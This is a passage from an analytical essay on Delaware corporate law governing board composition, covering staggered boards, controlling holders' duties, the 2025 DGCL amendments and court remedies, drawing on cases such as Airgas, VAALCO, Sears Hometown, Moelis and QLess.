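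The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in November. Ridgely (2010), in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products & Chemicals, Inc.*, agreed that the words were ambiguous but looked at how other companies understood them. Of the Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 with staggered boards, 58 used similar wording, and 46 of those, including Air Products, told their stockholders that directors served three-year terms. Ridgely held that the terms had to last approximately three years. He did not define "approximately", but he held that cutting the terms by eight months amounted to removing the directors without the 67% vote that the charter required.

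The evidence from other companies is weaker than Ridgely made it sound. A company that describes its directors' terms as three years long may be rounding, and has probably never thought about a January meeting. A better argument against the lower court's reading is that if only the calendar year counted, a company could hold one annual meeting in late December and the next in early January, and staggered terms would give hardly any protection.

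Clouser (2012), in *Staggered Boards and Annual Meetings*, criticises the ruling for helping directors to keep themselves in office, which is what the courts were worried about in *Blasius*. Airgas's directors certainly benefited. But the stockholders adopted this bylaw, and the directors were defending terms that had been in the charter since 1986. Atlas's directors had added seats in order to win. There is also a likeness to *Schnell*, with the sides reversed: the people who wanted an earlier meeting were the challengers, and the court again protected the timetable that everyone had been relying on. (Airgas argued only that the bylaw broke the charter and the statute, not that it was unfair.)

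### *VAALCO*: for-cause protection without staggered terms

*Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly-Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (Reder and Meyers, 2016) describes how institutional investors pressed VAALCO Energy, an oil and gas company in Houston, to give up its classified board. In 2010 VAALCO's stockholders approved a charter amendment that put every director up for election each year but left unchanged a separate clause under which stockholders could remove directors only for cause.

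VAALCO's market value fell by nearly 80% in the year to September 2015. Investors with about 11% of the stock began collecting stockholder consents to replace four of the seven directors, and the company replied that directors could be removed only for cause.

Laster ruled for the investors that December. Section 141(k) lets stockholders remove directors without cause, with listed exceptions, and VAALCO no longer fell within any of them. The company's best argument was that section 141(d) permits "1, 2 or 3 classes", so a board whose members all stand for election together might count as a classified board with one class. Laster called this somewhat oxymoronic. In any case, VAALCO had told its stockholders that it was declassifying the board, not reducing three classes to one.

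VAALCO also pointed out that about 175 other public companies had similar clauses. Laster answered that "wacky provisions" adopted by people who had not read the statute did not change what it meant. Two days later VAALCO settled. Two directors resigned, the investors chose one replacement, and the two sides agreed to pick the other together.

Common practice helped decide *Airgas* because a charter is a kind of contract, and when its wording is unclear it makes sense to ask what people who use the same wording take it to mean. The statute in *VAALCO* was clear, so other companies' mistaken practice carried no weight. After *VAALCO*, a company that wants its directors protected from removal without cause has to accept the public disadvantage of having a classified board.

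### What happened to 92 hostile bids

Bebchuk and colleagues collected 92 hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. Of the targets, 56 had staggered boards, 45 of them effective. No bidder won control of an effective staggered board through an election, even counting cases in which managers gave in shortly before a vote.

| Outcome soon after the bid | No effective staggered board | Effective staggered board |
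|---|---|---|
| The company stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Someone else bought it | 32% | 25% |

The study also compared the prices bidders paid, since a board that can refuse a bid might bargain for a better one. The median final premium was 38.5% at companies with effective staggered boards and 35% at the rest, a difference that did not come close to making up for the sales that never happened. The study estimated that effective staggered boards cost the stockholders of these targets 8% to 10% of their returns.

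The finding that no bidder won an election is not conclusive, because bidders ran proxy fights in 16 of the 45 cases and only the one at Circon reached a first vote. The other bidders may have given up because they knew they would lose, as the authors believe, but their proxy fights can't be counted as election defeats. The difference in how many companies stayed independent is better evidence, although the companies with effective staggered boards were also larger, with a median value of $704 million against $280 million, and more of them had other defences.

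In *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, Gordon mocks the idea that the result should shock anyone. The loss to stockholders does need an answer, but it is harder to measure because it depends on what the companies that stayed independent were later worth. The sample can't show how many bids staggered terms discourage, or how they affect the many companies that never receive a hostile bid.

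### Why studies of company value disagree

Later researchers studied whether staggered boards raise or lower a company's value. Bebchuk and Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Share prices have also tended to fall when companies adopted staggered terms. Other studies have found a positive effect or none. In some research, newly listed companies with takeover defences performed better over the long term than those without.

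Much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of telling cause from effect. A low share price makes a company an attractive takeover target, which gives its directors more reason to want protection, so low value might lead to staggered boards rather than the reverse. Researchers can try to get around this by comparing the same company before and after it adopts or drops a staggered board, but companies do not make that change at random. In the 2000s many dropped their staggered boards under pressure from investors, and a company under such pressure is usually changing in other ways too.

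The studies also measure different things. The 2002 study looked at what happens once a bid arrives, when a staggered board is most likely to cost stockholders money. Tobin's Q is supposed to capture every effect, including any benefit from directors who can plan for several years. Some of the staggered boards in a large sample will be easy to get around, as 11 of the 56 were in the 2002 study, and directors without staggered terms can still adopt a poison pill overnight. The effect may also vary by company. Staggered terms might help a young company whose research is hard for outsiders to value and harm an old one whose managers have run out of ideas, in which case an average would not be a good measure of the effect on either.

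There is strong evidence that effective staggered boards block hostile bids, but no strong evidence on whether they make companies better or worse.

Large investors have mostly decided against staggered boards. In 1998, 59% of a sample of 2,421 major American companies had them. By 2010, according to Ridgely, 89 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 still had one and 99 had given theirs up in the previous ten years. Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) counted 19 stockholder proposals to end staggered terms in the first half of 2026, compared with 29 in all of 2025. The fall may partly reflect how many large companies have already ended them. Such proposals still do relatively well when they reach a vote, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Preview* (2026).

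The share of companies that had staggered boards when they went public rose from 34% around 1990 to over 70% in 2001. Anthropic also plans to stagger its directors' terms.

### Continuity or self-protection

The usual argument for staggered terms is continuity. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, lists institutional consistency among the functions of staggered terms. Two-thirds of the board has always served for at least a year, and a director with two years left can support a project that will lose money until then. A board that shareholders cannot quickly replace can also hold out for a better takeover offer.

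*Airgas* gives this argument some support. By December 2010 Air Products had raised its bid to $70 a share, and Airgas's directors thought the company was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. The three directors Air Products had nominated had promised to take a fresh look. They questioned the forecasts, asked for and got another financial adviser, and concluded that the rest of the board was right. One of them told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill." If stockholders had been able to replace the whole board in September, they might have sold before anyone from outside had seen the company's numbers.

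The argument against classified boards is that directors who are hard to replace have less reason to listen to stockholders. In a small example Westcott gives from 2026, John Chevedden, an investor who files hundreds of stockholder proposals, urged votes against 20 directors whose companies had excluded his proposals. Six of them weren't up for election because their boards were classified. This made little difference that year because the others won easily, but stockholders with a better complaint would have had the same problem.

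Continuity also seems a weak reason for the whole arrangement. Stockholders who like their directors can re-elect them every year, and mostly do, so staggered terms add continuity only when stockholders do not want it. Bebchuk and colleagues proposed a compromise that would let companies keep their staggered boards and directors keep their seats. Once the directors had lost one election fought over a bid, however, a court would stop them from using a poison pill to block the sale.

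The Court of Chancery did not adopt that rule in 2011, when it let Airgas keep its pill. The judge thought the pill had already served its purpose and that the stockholders had all the information they needed. But he also thought *Airgas* was a poor test of the rule, because Air Products' nominees had not promised to remove the pill when they ran, and once elected they agreed to keep it.

### Why a board can keep staggered terms but not impose them

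The judge felt bound by *Versata v. Selectica*, a 2010 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a classified board combined with a poison pill is not preclusive, because the combination delays a determined bidder without stopping it. This at first seems inconsistent with *Pell* and *Vejseli*, where the directors had removed seats from that year's election and the judges did not accept the next year's election as a substitute.

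Staggered terms differ from what the directors did at Cogentix and Ionic in who created the delay and when. Staggered terms come from the charter, the initial bylaws or a stockholder vote. People who buy the shares can find out about them and pay less if they object, and a challenger can plan for two elections from the start. Those directors added a further obstacle on their own, after they could see who the challenger was.

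Bebchuk and colleagues raise a good objection to the idea that stockholders consented to staggered boards. Most companies that had them in 2002 had adopted them before 1990, when it was not yet clear that courts would let directors keep a poison pill in place for as long as they held office. Stockholders who had agreed to a modest delay thus ended up giving directors something close to a veto over takeovers. Where the staggered terms were in the charter, stockholders could not remove them without the directors' help. Consent is therefore better as an explanation of why the law allows these boards than as evidence that stockholders wanted them.

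A board that tried to stagger its terms in the middle of a contest would usually fail the first check, because section 141(d) does not let directors stagger terms through a bylaw they adopt themselves. The board might instead sell stock to an ally who would vote for the change, but *Coster* would apply to that sale. *Coster* should also apply if the stockholders had approved staggered terms and the directors, with a challenge under way, used their power to assign seats to put themselves in the class that is up for election last.

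Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, was one of three directors who lost their seats on September 15, 2010. Eight days later the board expanded from nine seats to ten and gave him the new one. The lawsuits were about the meeting date and the poison pill, so neither court decided whether the expansion was fair. It barely affected control, since Air Products would still have had six of ten seats after winning a second election. But the stockholders had just voted McCausland out, and a judge applying *Liquid Audio* would have had reason to ask why he could not attend board meetings as chief executive, without a vote.

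## When a controlling holder changes the board

*Schnell*, *Blasius* and *Coster* all protect voters from directors. They fit poorly when the person changing the board already has most of the votes. Frankino, who held 55% of the stock, could enlarge his company's board without stopping anyone from voting. A majority holder can normally also replace an unclassified board by written consent. The minority stockholders are the ones at risk. They could not have won an election anyway, and their main protection is often the directors whom the controlling holder wants to replace.

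### What a controlling holder owes

Stockholders are mostly free to vote selfishly. The Delaware Supreme Court said in 1987 that their motives may be "for personal profit, or determined by whim or caprice", as long as they violate no duty to other stockholders. Laster (2024), in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, complained that lawyers far too often quote this passage without the condition. The condition matters because a controlling holder owes duties to the company and its minority stockholders. Drawing on decisions going back to 1930, he concluded that those duties depend on how the holder uses its power.

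| What the controlling holder does | What it owes the company and the minority |
|---|---|
| Votes against a change, or refuses to sell its shares | Nothing that a court will enforce |
| Uses its votes to make a change, such as removing directors or amending bylaws | Not to harm them intentionally or through gross negligence |
| Runs the company through its influence over directors and managers | The same duties as a director |

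The duty in the middle row is lighter than a director's. Directors must try to advance the company's interests and believe that they are doing so, while a controlling holder using its votes only has to avoid deliberate or reckless harm.

### Two bylaws that required unanimity

In *Frantz v. EAC* (1985), a majority holder amended the bylaws so that the board could act only by unanimous vote, because the directors were planning to dilute its stake enough that it would lose control. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the bylaw.

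Conrad Black used much the same device at Hollinger International, a newspaper publisher he controlled. He had promised in writing to support the board's search for a buyer, but pursued a different deal that suited him better. To keep the board from stopping him, he adopted a bylaw requiring it to act unanimously, which gave him a veto as a director. In *Hollinger v. Black* (2004), Strine struck the bylaw down because its purpose and effect were unfair, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

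Laster reconciles the two cases by asking who was defending the existing state of affairs. The holder in *Frantz* was protecting a majority it already had. At Hollinger, the existing arrangement was the sale process Black had agreed to, and he knowingly harmed the company by breaking it. This explains the results, but it will often be hard to decide who is defending the existing state of affairs. A unanimity bylaw is itself a large change to how a board works, and most controlling holders have not made a written promise that a court could use as a starting point.

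### When the board tries to dilute its controller

*CBS v. National Amusements* (2018) shows the same conflict from the directors' side. National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, had about 80% of the votes at CBS but only about 10% of the equity, because most CBS shares had no vote. A committee of independent directors feared that National Amusements would force CBS to merge with Viacom, which it also controlled, so the committee proposed a dividend of voting shares to all stockholders. The dividend would have cut National Amusements to about 17% of the votes.

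National Amusements could have replaced the directors before they acted, so CBS asked the Court of Chancery to freeze its voting power until the board met. While the request was pending, National Amusements amended the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve a dividend, which gave its few allies on the board a veto.

Chancellor Bouchard refused to freeze National Amusements' votes. He thought CBS had an arguable claim that National Amusements would breach its duties. But a judge could set aside an unfair act afterwards, and stopping a majority holder from voting before it had acted would have been extraordinary. The CBS board approved the dividend anyway, subject to the court's permission, and the two sides settled that September before any ruling on whether the dividend was lawful.

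The case therefore left open whether directors may ever dilute a majority holder to protect the other stockholders. UIP's directors diluted a half-owner in *Coster*, but she could not have removed them first. A controlling holder who hears of such a plan can usually act before the board does.

### *Sears Hometown*: removing two directors out of three

Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores had two businesses. Hometown steadily lost money, while Outlet had just had its first profitable year in five. Eddie Lampert controlled the company through his investment funds. In early 2019, a committee of three independent directors wanted to liquidate Hometown within about eight weeks and keep Outlet. They told Lampert they would start on April 15 unless he agreed to a deal. The stock was trading at around $2 a share when he offered $2.25 a share for the whole company and they asked for $9.50.

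On April 15 Lampert acted by written consent. He amended the bylaws so that 90% of the board would have to approve liquidating Hometown in two votes at least 30 business days apart. He also removed two of the three committee members, whom he saw as the main obstacles to a deal. He replaced them with two people suggested by a friend whose fund had provided most of the financing for another of his purchases.

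The minority stockholders argued that the intervention was unfair in itself, because the DGCL gives the board, not the stockholders, the job of managing the company. Laster rejected this because the courts in *Frantz* and *Hollinger* had both judged a controller's bylaw on its facts. He applied enhanced scrutiny, though he had found no earlier court that used it for this kind of action. He reasoned that if directors face that test when they interfere with the stockholders' powers, a controlling holder should face it when it interferes with the board's. Lampert therefore had to prove a proper purpose and a reasonable response.

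Lampert met the test even though he had no written analysis of the liquidation. He had decades of experience in retail and had lived through several large bankruptcies, and he thought the committee had overlooked the cost of breaking contracts with hundreds of store owners. Later events supported his view. When the company tried to liquidate 121 stores in bankruptcy, it raised much less than it expected, and the committee had planned to close about 500 without a bankruptcy court's protection.

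Lampert's means were more doubtful. Laster accepted that Lampert might have achieved the same result by removing one director, or none, but upheld both measures because they fell within a range of reasonable choices. This standard is more lenient than *Coster*, under which directors may do only what is necessary. The difference is defensible because a majority holder bears most of the loss from its own mistakes and directors usually do not, but the more lenient standard gives minority holders less protection.

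The intervention later cost Lampert money. The one remaining committee member negotiated a sale of the whole company to him, and the minority received $3.21 a share in total. Laster reviewed the sale for entire fairness and found that the price was too low and that removing the other two committee members had tilted the bargaining in Lampert's favor. He awarded the minority another $1.78 a share, about $18.3 million, even though Lampert seemed to have believed the deal was fair. A controller can thus lawfully remove directors who oppose it and still owe damages if their removal helps make a later deal with the remaining directors unfair.

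(Lampert acted in the middle of a dispute. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that Laster did not decide whether a controller who changes the board on a clear day would face the same scrutiny or the business judgment rule.)

### Control by contract

A founder whose stake is shrinking may want to keep control of the board without owning a majority of the votes. One way is to sign a contract with the company while still controlling it. Ken Moelis did this in April 2014, the day before shares in his investment bank began trading. The agreement required the board to get his written approval before taking 18 kinds of action, and it set rules for who would sit on the board.

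A shareholder pension fund sued in 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) held that the approval rights were invalid because they covered nearly everything a board can do. As in *Quickturn*, the restrictions violated section 141(a) because they were not in the charter. He then reviewed each rule on the board's membership separately.

| What the agreement provided | Ruling |
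|---|---|
| The board could have no more than 11 seats | Invalid |
| The board had to recommend Moelis's candidates to the stockholders | Invalid |
| The board had to replace any departing Moelis director with another of his choice | Invalid |
| Moelis could name candidates for a majority of the seats | Valid on its face |
| The board had to nominate those candidates | Valid on its face |
| The company had to make reasonable efforts to get them elected and keep them in office | Valid on its face |

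The invalid terms took a decision away from the directors, while the valid ones helped Moelis put candidates forward and left the choice to the stockholders. The company argued that every contract limits a board, so a court that struck down this one would have no basis for upholding an ordinary supply agreement. Laster answered that the two kinds of agreement can be told apart without an exact definition of either, just as people can tell a house cat from a lion. This agreement had no commercial deal behind it and no end date, and its only purpose was to settle who governed the company.

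He also held that nearly all of these terms would have been valid in the charter. The board could even have added them without a stockholder vote by issuing Moelis a single preferred share with special rights, sometimes called a golden share. (Under the structure Anthropic set out for going public, a single share gives its founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but the Trust's Class T stock elects most of the directors.) That makes the ruling look rather formal, since nobody disputed that investors knew about the agreement when they bought their shares. But the statute specifies the charter, which is a public document that people know to read.

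Three months later, Laster (2024), in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc*, considered a similar agreement at an insurance company. The founder and his partners had sold shares, reducing their votes from about 70% to 23%, but the company still needed the founder's approval for 12 kinds of decision, including any change in the size of the board. A stockholder challenged only three of these approval rights. The company had meanwhile agreed that the founder would consent to anything all eight independent directors supported, and this was enough to save the challenged rights under section 141(a). Two of them still failed under other sections, which give the board authority over officers and over proposing charter amendments.

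According to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, *Moelis* put thousands of agreements in doubt. Within months, the legislature added section 122(18) to the DGCL, which lets a company agree with current or future stockholders not to take particular actions, or to take them only with someone's consent, despite section 141(a). The company must receive some benefit in return, as judged by the board, and the contract cannot contain a term that would be unlawful in a charter. Directors still owe their duties when they sign. A board that granted an ally a veto over new seats in the middle of a proxy contest should still have to justify it under *Coster*.

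The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* appeal continued. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that delay is a defence if a contract is voidable, meaning that it stands until someone successfully challenges it, but not if it was void from the start. The justices treated the agreement as voidable because the company could lawfully have achieved the same result through its charter. Laster's observation about the golden share therefore became a reason to save the agreement. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. That question matters little for new agreements, which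 section 122(18) now governs.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

Delaware's March 2025 amendments to section 144 concern deals in which a director, officer or controlling holder has a conflict of interest. Before then, a controlling holder that dealt with its own company usually had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, unless it had agreed at the outset to require approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the minority's shares. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger, 2025) describes the main changes.

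- Either safeguard alone now protects most deals with a controlling holder. A deal that buys out the minority still needs both, or else proof that it is fair. The minority vote now needs only a majority of the votes cast.
- A protected deal cannot lead to damages or to a court order against the people involved for breach of their duties.
- A holder counts as controlling only if it has a majority of the votes, has the right to choose a majority of the directors, or has at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to a majority holder's.
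- Controlling holders no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care, though they still do for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

Someone with the right to choose most of the directors is a controlling holder, even without a majority of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation seems to qualify because it appoints OpenAI's directors. The founder in *Wagner* might no longer qualify, because his group's share of the votes had fallen to 23%. The group's power to block decisions would not be enough unless it could also choose most of the board.

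Under section 144(d)(6) of the Delaware Code, the amendments' new protections do not limit a court's power to issue injunctions against devices "designed or intended to deter, delay, or preclude a change of control" or a change in the board's membership. They also do not protect an act that violates the DGCL, the charter or the bylaws. A judge can therefore still block a bylaw like the one in *Hollinger* or a board expansion like the one in *Blasius*, even if a committee has approved it.

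The wording refers only to injunctions, however, so someone who finds out afterward and wants damages may find it less useful. It also does not modify the separate rule on the duty of care. If Lampert had removed the two directors recklessly but in good faith, a court could probably still have reversed the removals, but the minority could not have collected damages for carelessness.

Lampert's purchase of the company would not have qualified for the new protection either. Buying out the minority requires both committee approval and a minority vote, and the deal had no minority vote. The committee must also have at least two members, and he had left only one.

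The amendments also apply to earlier deals, except those already in court by February 17, 2025. In *Rutledge v. Clearway* (2026), stockholders argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's equity power and cancelled existing claims. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices rejected both arguments.

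### Leaving Delaware

A controlling holder who dislikes these limits can try to reincorporate the company in another state. With the board's support, holders of a majority of the outstanding stock can normally convert a Delaware corporation into one governed by another state's law. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says many people saw the 2025 amendments as an effort to keep companies that were considering leaving.

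Greg Maffei controlled Tripadvisor through its parent. In 2023, the boards of both companies proposed to reincorporate in Nevada, where directors and controlling holders have more protection from lawsuits. His votes carried both proposals, although most of the other stockholders did not support them. Laster held in 2024 that the defendants might have to prove the move was fair, because the extra protection could be a benefit the minority did not share. He did not block the move, but he left open a claim for damages.

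The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) and applied the business judgment rule. The stockholders had not alleged that the move was meant to avoid a particular lawsuit or prepare for a particular deal, so the value of being harder to sue in future was too speculative to count as a special benefit. This is the same clear-day reasoning, and under it stockholders may still be able to challenge a move made during a fight over the company's board.

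The decision matters to anyone relying on the protections described here, because they come mostly from Delaware judges rather than from the company's own documents. A majority holder with a cooperative board can give them up for all stockholders by reincorporating the company elsewhere, as long as it does so before there is a dispute. A charter that requires a higher vote to change the board should therefore require the same vote to move the company out of Delaware by conversion or merger.

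### Ben & Jerry's: changing who is eligible

A parent company can also change a protected board without adding seats or voting directors out. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down in 2021, when the independent directors ended sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the licensee permanent rights. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors could do whatever they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed".

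Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2024, accusing it of silencing the company's political statements. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and in December 2025 Magnum introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service. Under these rules, the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving directors could not stay.

A nine-year limit is reasonable, and many companies have something like it because directors who serve for a long time can become less independent. But Magnum's new rules came during a dispute. They disqualified the chair of a board that was already suing, and they took effect at once instead of applying only to future appointments. The directors still had the right to choose their successors, but that right means much less if the parent can decide when they have to leave.

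Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont company and its board's protection comes largely from the 2000 sale agreement, so the Delaware cases do not decide the dispute, but they suggest how a Delaware judge would approach it. *Crown EMAK* held that stockholders could not end directors' terms by eliminating their seats, and a similar argument could be made against ending terms by adding a new qualification. If the qualification survived that argument, the judge would look at its timing and at which directors it removed.

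On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but the claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Ten days later, the company announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). If that is true, Magnum had a better reason than a term limit to want her gone, though it would not explain why the other two directors also had to leave.

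## Who can sue, how fast, and what a court can undo

Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2024, and almost two years later a judge was still deciding which claims could go ahead. A company can't wait that long to learn who its directors are, because the contracts it signs in the meantime may depend on who they are. Delaware therefore has faster procedures for these disputes, including three in the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it.

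| Section | What it is for | Who can use it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Inspecting records | Stockholders with a proper purpose, and directors for a purpose related to their role | For a stockholder, once the company refuses a written demand or ignores it for five business days |
| 211 | Forcing an overdue annual meeting | Any stockholder or director | 30 days after the missed date, or after 13 months without a meeting if the company set no date |
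| 225 | Deciding who validly holds office | Any stockholder or director, and an officer whose own position is in dispute | As soon as the disputed change happens |

### Records and overdue meetings

A stockholder who suspects that a board changed its size for a bad reason can start by asking for the minutes. The demand must be under oath and describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable precision. Since 2025, section 220 has mostly covered formal documents, such as the bylaws, board minutes, the papers directors received and their independence questionnaires. To get anything else, a stockholder generally needs a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. A judge can more easily order a substitute for missing minutes.

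The text messages that hurt Ionic's directors would have been hard to get this way, but a stockholder who has already sued can seek such messages as evidence in the lawsuit. A sitting director is in a better position than a stockholder, because the company must prove that the director's purpose is improper.

Section 211 applies when a board tries to keep its seats by not holding an election. The Court of Chancery can set the meeting's date, place and record date. Whoever attends that meeting counts as a quorum, so the incumbents' allies cannot block the election by staying away. The court can also appoint a magistrate to run the election, and it can punish directors for contempt if they disobey. Contempt is the more serious threat, because the penalty on the company itself is at most $5,000.

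### Deciding who is a director

Section 225 lets a judge rule on any election, appointment, removal or resignation, and order a new election if no valid one took place. Both undisputed directors and people who claim to be directors can sue. According to Fox Rothschild's *Disputes Over Board Composition or Officer Position*, the court does not consider other wrongdoing unless it affects who holds office. The court leaves claims for damages to another case or a later stage.

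Under Section 225, the court can remove a validly elected director only after a conviction or judgment for certain serious misconduct, and only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

The cases about the software companies Allegro and QLess, described below, each took about four months from complaint to judgment. Appeals added five months in one and almost ten in the other. A judge can act faster to stop something that has not happened yet, as Laster did the day before Cogentix's meeting.

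Four months is still long enough for whoever holds office to issue stock or change the board again. Judges therefore often enter a status quo order, which typically lets one side run the daily business but bars unusual steps without the other side's consent or the court's permission. At Allegro, such an order lasted through the trial, and Laster kept part of it in force during the appeal.

Courts usually restore the earlier position. They cancelled the new seats at Atlas and Liquid Audio, returned Chris-Craft's meeting to its original January date, and made Ionic restore a seat and reopen nominations. They can also reinstate a director or cancel shares. If a company wrongly refuses to show a stockholder the list of voters before a meeting, the court can postpone the meeting or void its results. These remedies don't guarantee that the challengers will win. Blasius got the new seats at Atlas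 cancelled but still lost the vote.

### Void and voidable acts

A challenger who is right about what a board did can still lose for waiting too long, depending largely on whether the act was void or only voidable.

A void act has no legal effect from the start, and traditionally neither delay nor later approval could cure it. If shares are void, so are the votes cast with them, which may undo the election of directors and then the decisions those directors made. A voidable act stands until a court sets it aside. The company can ratify it, and a judge can let it stand if the challenger delayed unreasonably to the other side's detriment (laches) or behaved as though the act was valid (acquiescence).

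The Delaware Supreme Court's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014) shows how much the label can matter. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, which made software for energy traders, and owned most of its common stock. In November 2012 the other four directors removed him as chief executive at a regular board meeting. They gave him no warning beforehand because he still had access to the company's bank accounts and technology. One of them also gave him a false reason for the company lawyer's attendance.

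Klaassen helped his successor settle in and negotiated for a consulting job. He also signed a document removing the successor from the audit committee, on which employees could not serve. He sued seven months after the meeting.

The justices held that a board's act is voidable if it breaches equity, and that Klaassen's conduct amounted to accepting his removal, whatever he privately intended. They did not decide whether the directors had wrongly deceived him.

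The rules in *Schnell*, *Blasius* and *Coster* are all equitable, so people relying on them should object at once and avoid treating the new board as legitimate. The need to object promptly penalises someone who spends months looking for a settlement, and the challengers in *Schnell* nearly lost for that reason.

People challenging a board's violation of the statute, charter or bylaws used to have more time to sue, because judges often treated such acts as void. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Effect Of Notice Bylaw Violation* describes a 2017 ruling that a vote was void because it violated a bylaw requiring notice.

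The Delaware Supreme Court's *Moelis* decision narrowed the category of void acts. A challenger must now show that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result; otherwise the act is only voidable. The court drew this test from *Nevins*, in which a company gave two days' notice of a meeting instead of ten. What happened at the meeting was only voidable because the company could have given the full ten days' notice. In May 2026, the court followed *Moelis* in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* and reversed Laster's *Wagner* ruling because that challenge had also come too late.

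Laster applied the new test in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026). Goosehead's founders had a contractual veto over several board decisions, including any change in the board's size. A stockholder sued, and the parties agreed to a settlement that kept the veto except where the directors' duties required them to act. The veto was at most voidable because the company could have put it in its charter, so Laster approved the settlement. He could not have done so if the veto had been void, because even a court cannot validate a void act of that kind. He welcomed the new test because void acts had caused companies serious problems, but he thought *Nevins* was a weak basis for it because people can waive their right to notice.

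How the test applies to board seats is not settled. Suppose a charter fixes the board at five and the directors add two seats by resolution. The older approach would make the expansion void. The company could have reached seven seats by amending its charter, which suggests that the expansion is now only voidable. But the justices also counted acts that a charter specifically prohibits as void, and a fixed number looks much like a prohibition. An opponent should sue promptly, because a prompt lawsuit works under either label. (The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* finds similar uncertainty about bylaws on nominations.)

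### Repairing a defective act

Since April 2014, sections 204 and 205 of the DGCL have let companies repair many void acts. The company must have had the power to take the action, and the defect must be a missed step. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) gives examples such as a missing vote, notice or filing.

Under section 204, the company can ratify the act without going to court. Under section 205, the company, a director or a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to rule on a ratification or to validate the act itself. Even someone whose shares are in doubt can apply. The court can attach conditions or refuse.

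The Delaware Code's *Proceedings regarding validity of defective corporate acts and stock* generally gives opponents 120 days to challenge a ratification. The limit does not apply if the company failed to follow section 204, or if the challenger should have received notice and did not.

Ratification under section 204 protects an act only from being void or voidable "solely as a result of a failure of authorization". If the incumbents in the earlier example expanded their board from five seats to seven in April without a proper quorum, they might be able to fix the quorum defect this way, but stockholders could still challenge the expansion based on the incumbents' motive.

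### The ambush at QLess

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.* (2021) concerned a founder who took back control of his company in one evening. Alex Bäcker had co-founded QLess, a queue-management software company. He owned most of its common stock, which elected two of the five directors, and he had filled those seats with himself and his father, Ricardo. Two investment firms, Palisades and Altos, each controlled one seat, and the fifth director was independent.

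In June 2019 the board removed Bäcker as chief executive after an outside law firm confirmed many of the employees' complaints about him. His successor, Kevin Grauman, started in September. Altos's director resigned that month, leaving four directors. The board planned to meet on November 15 to fill the Altos seat, add a sixth seat and give it to Grauman.

On the morning of November 14 the independent director resigned. The two Bäckers now outnumbered the one remaining investor director, Jeff Anderson of Palisades, but they needed him at the meeting to make a quorum. Bäcker began drafting a secret agenda. A few hours after the resignation, he emailed the board to ask Grauman for the meeting papers "so that we may all do our homework".

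Anderson joined the meeting. The Bäckers fired Grauman, made Alex chief executive and finance chief, and created the sixth seat for him. They gave Alex's old seat to a consultant and changed the bylaws so that three directors would be a quorum, which let them run the company without Anderson. Anderson objected to every vote.

Palisades sued five days later. The Court of Chancery cancelled everything the Bäckers had done at the meeting because they had tricked Anderson into attending, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The Bäckers still had two of the three sitting directors, so the judgment did not put the investors in charge. But the Bäckers again could not hold a meeting without Anderson.

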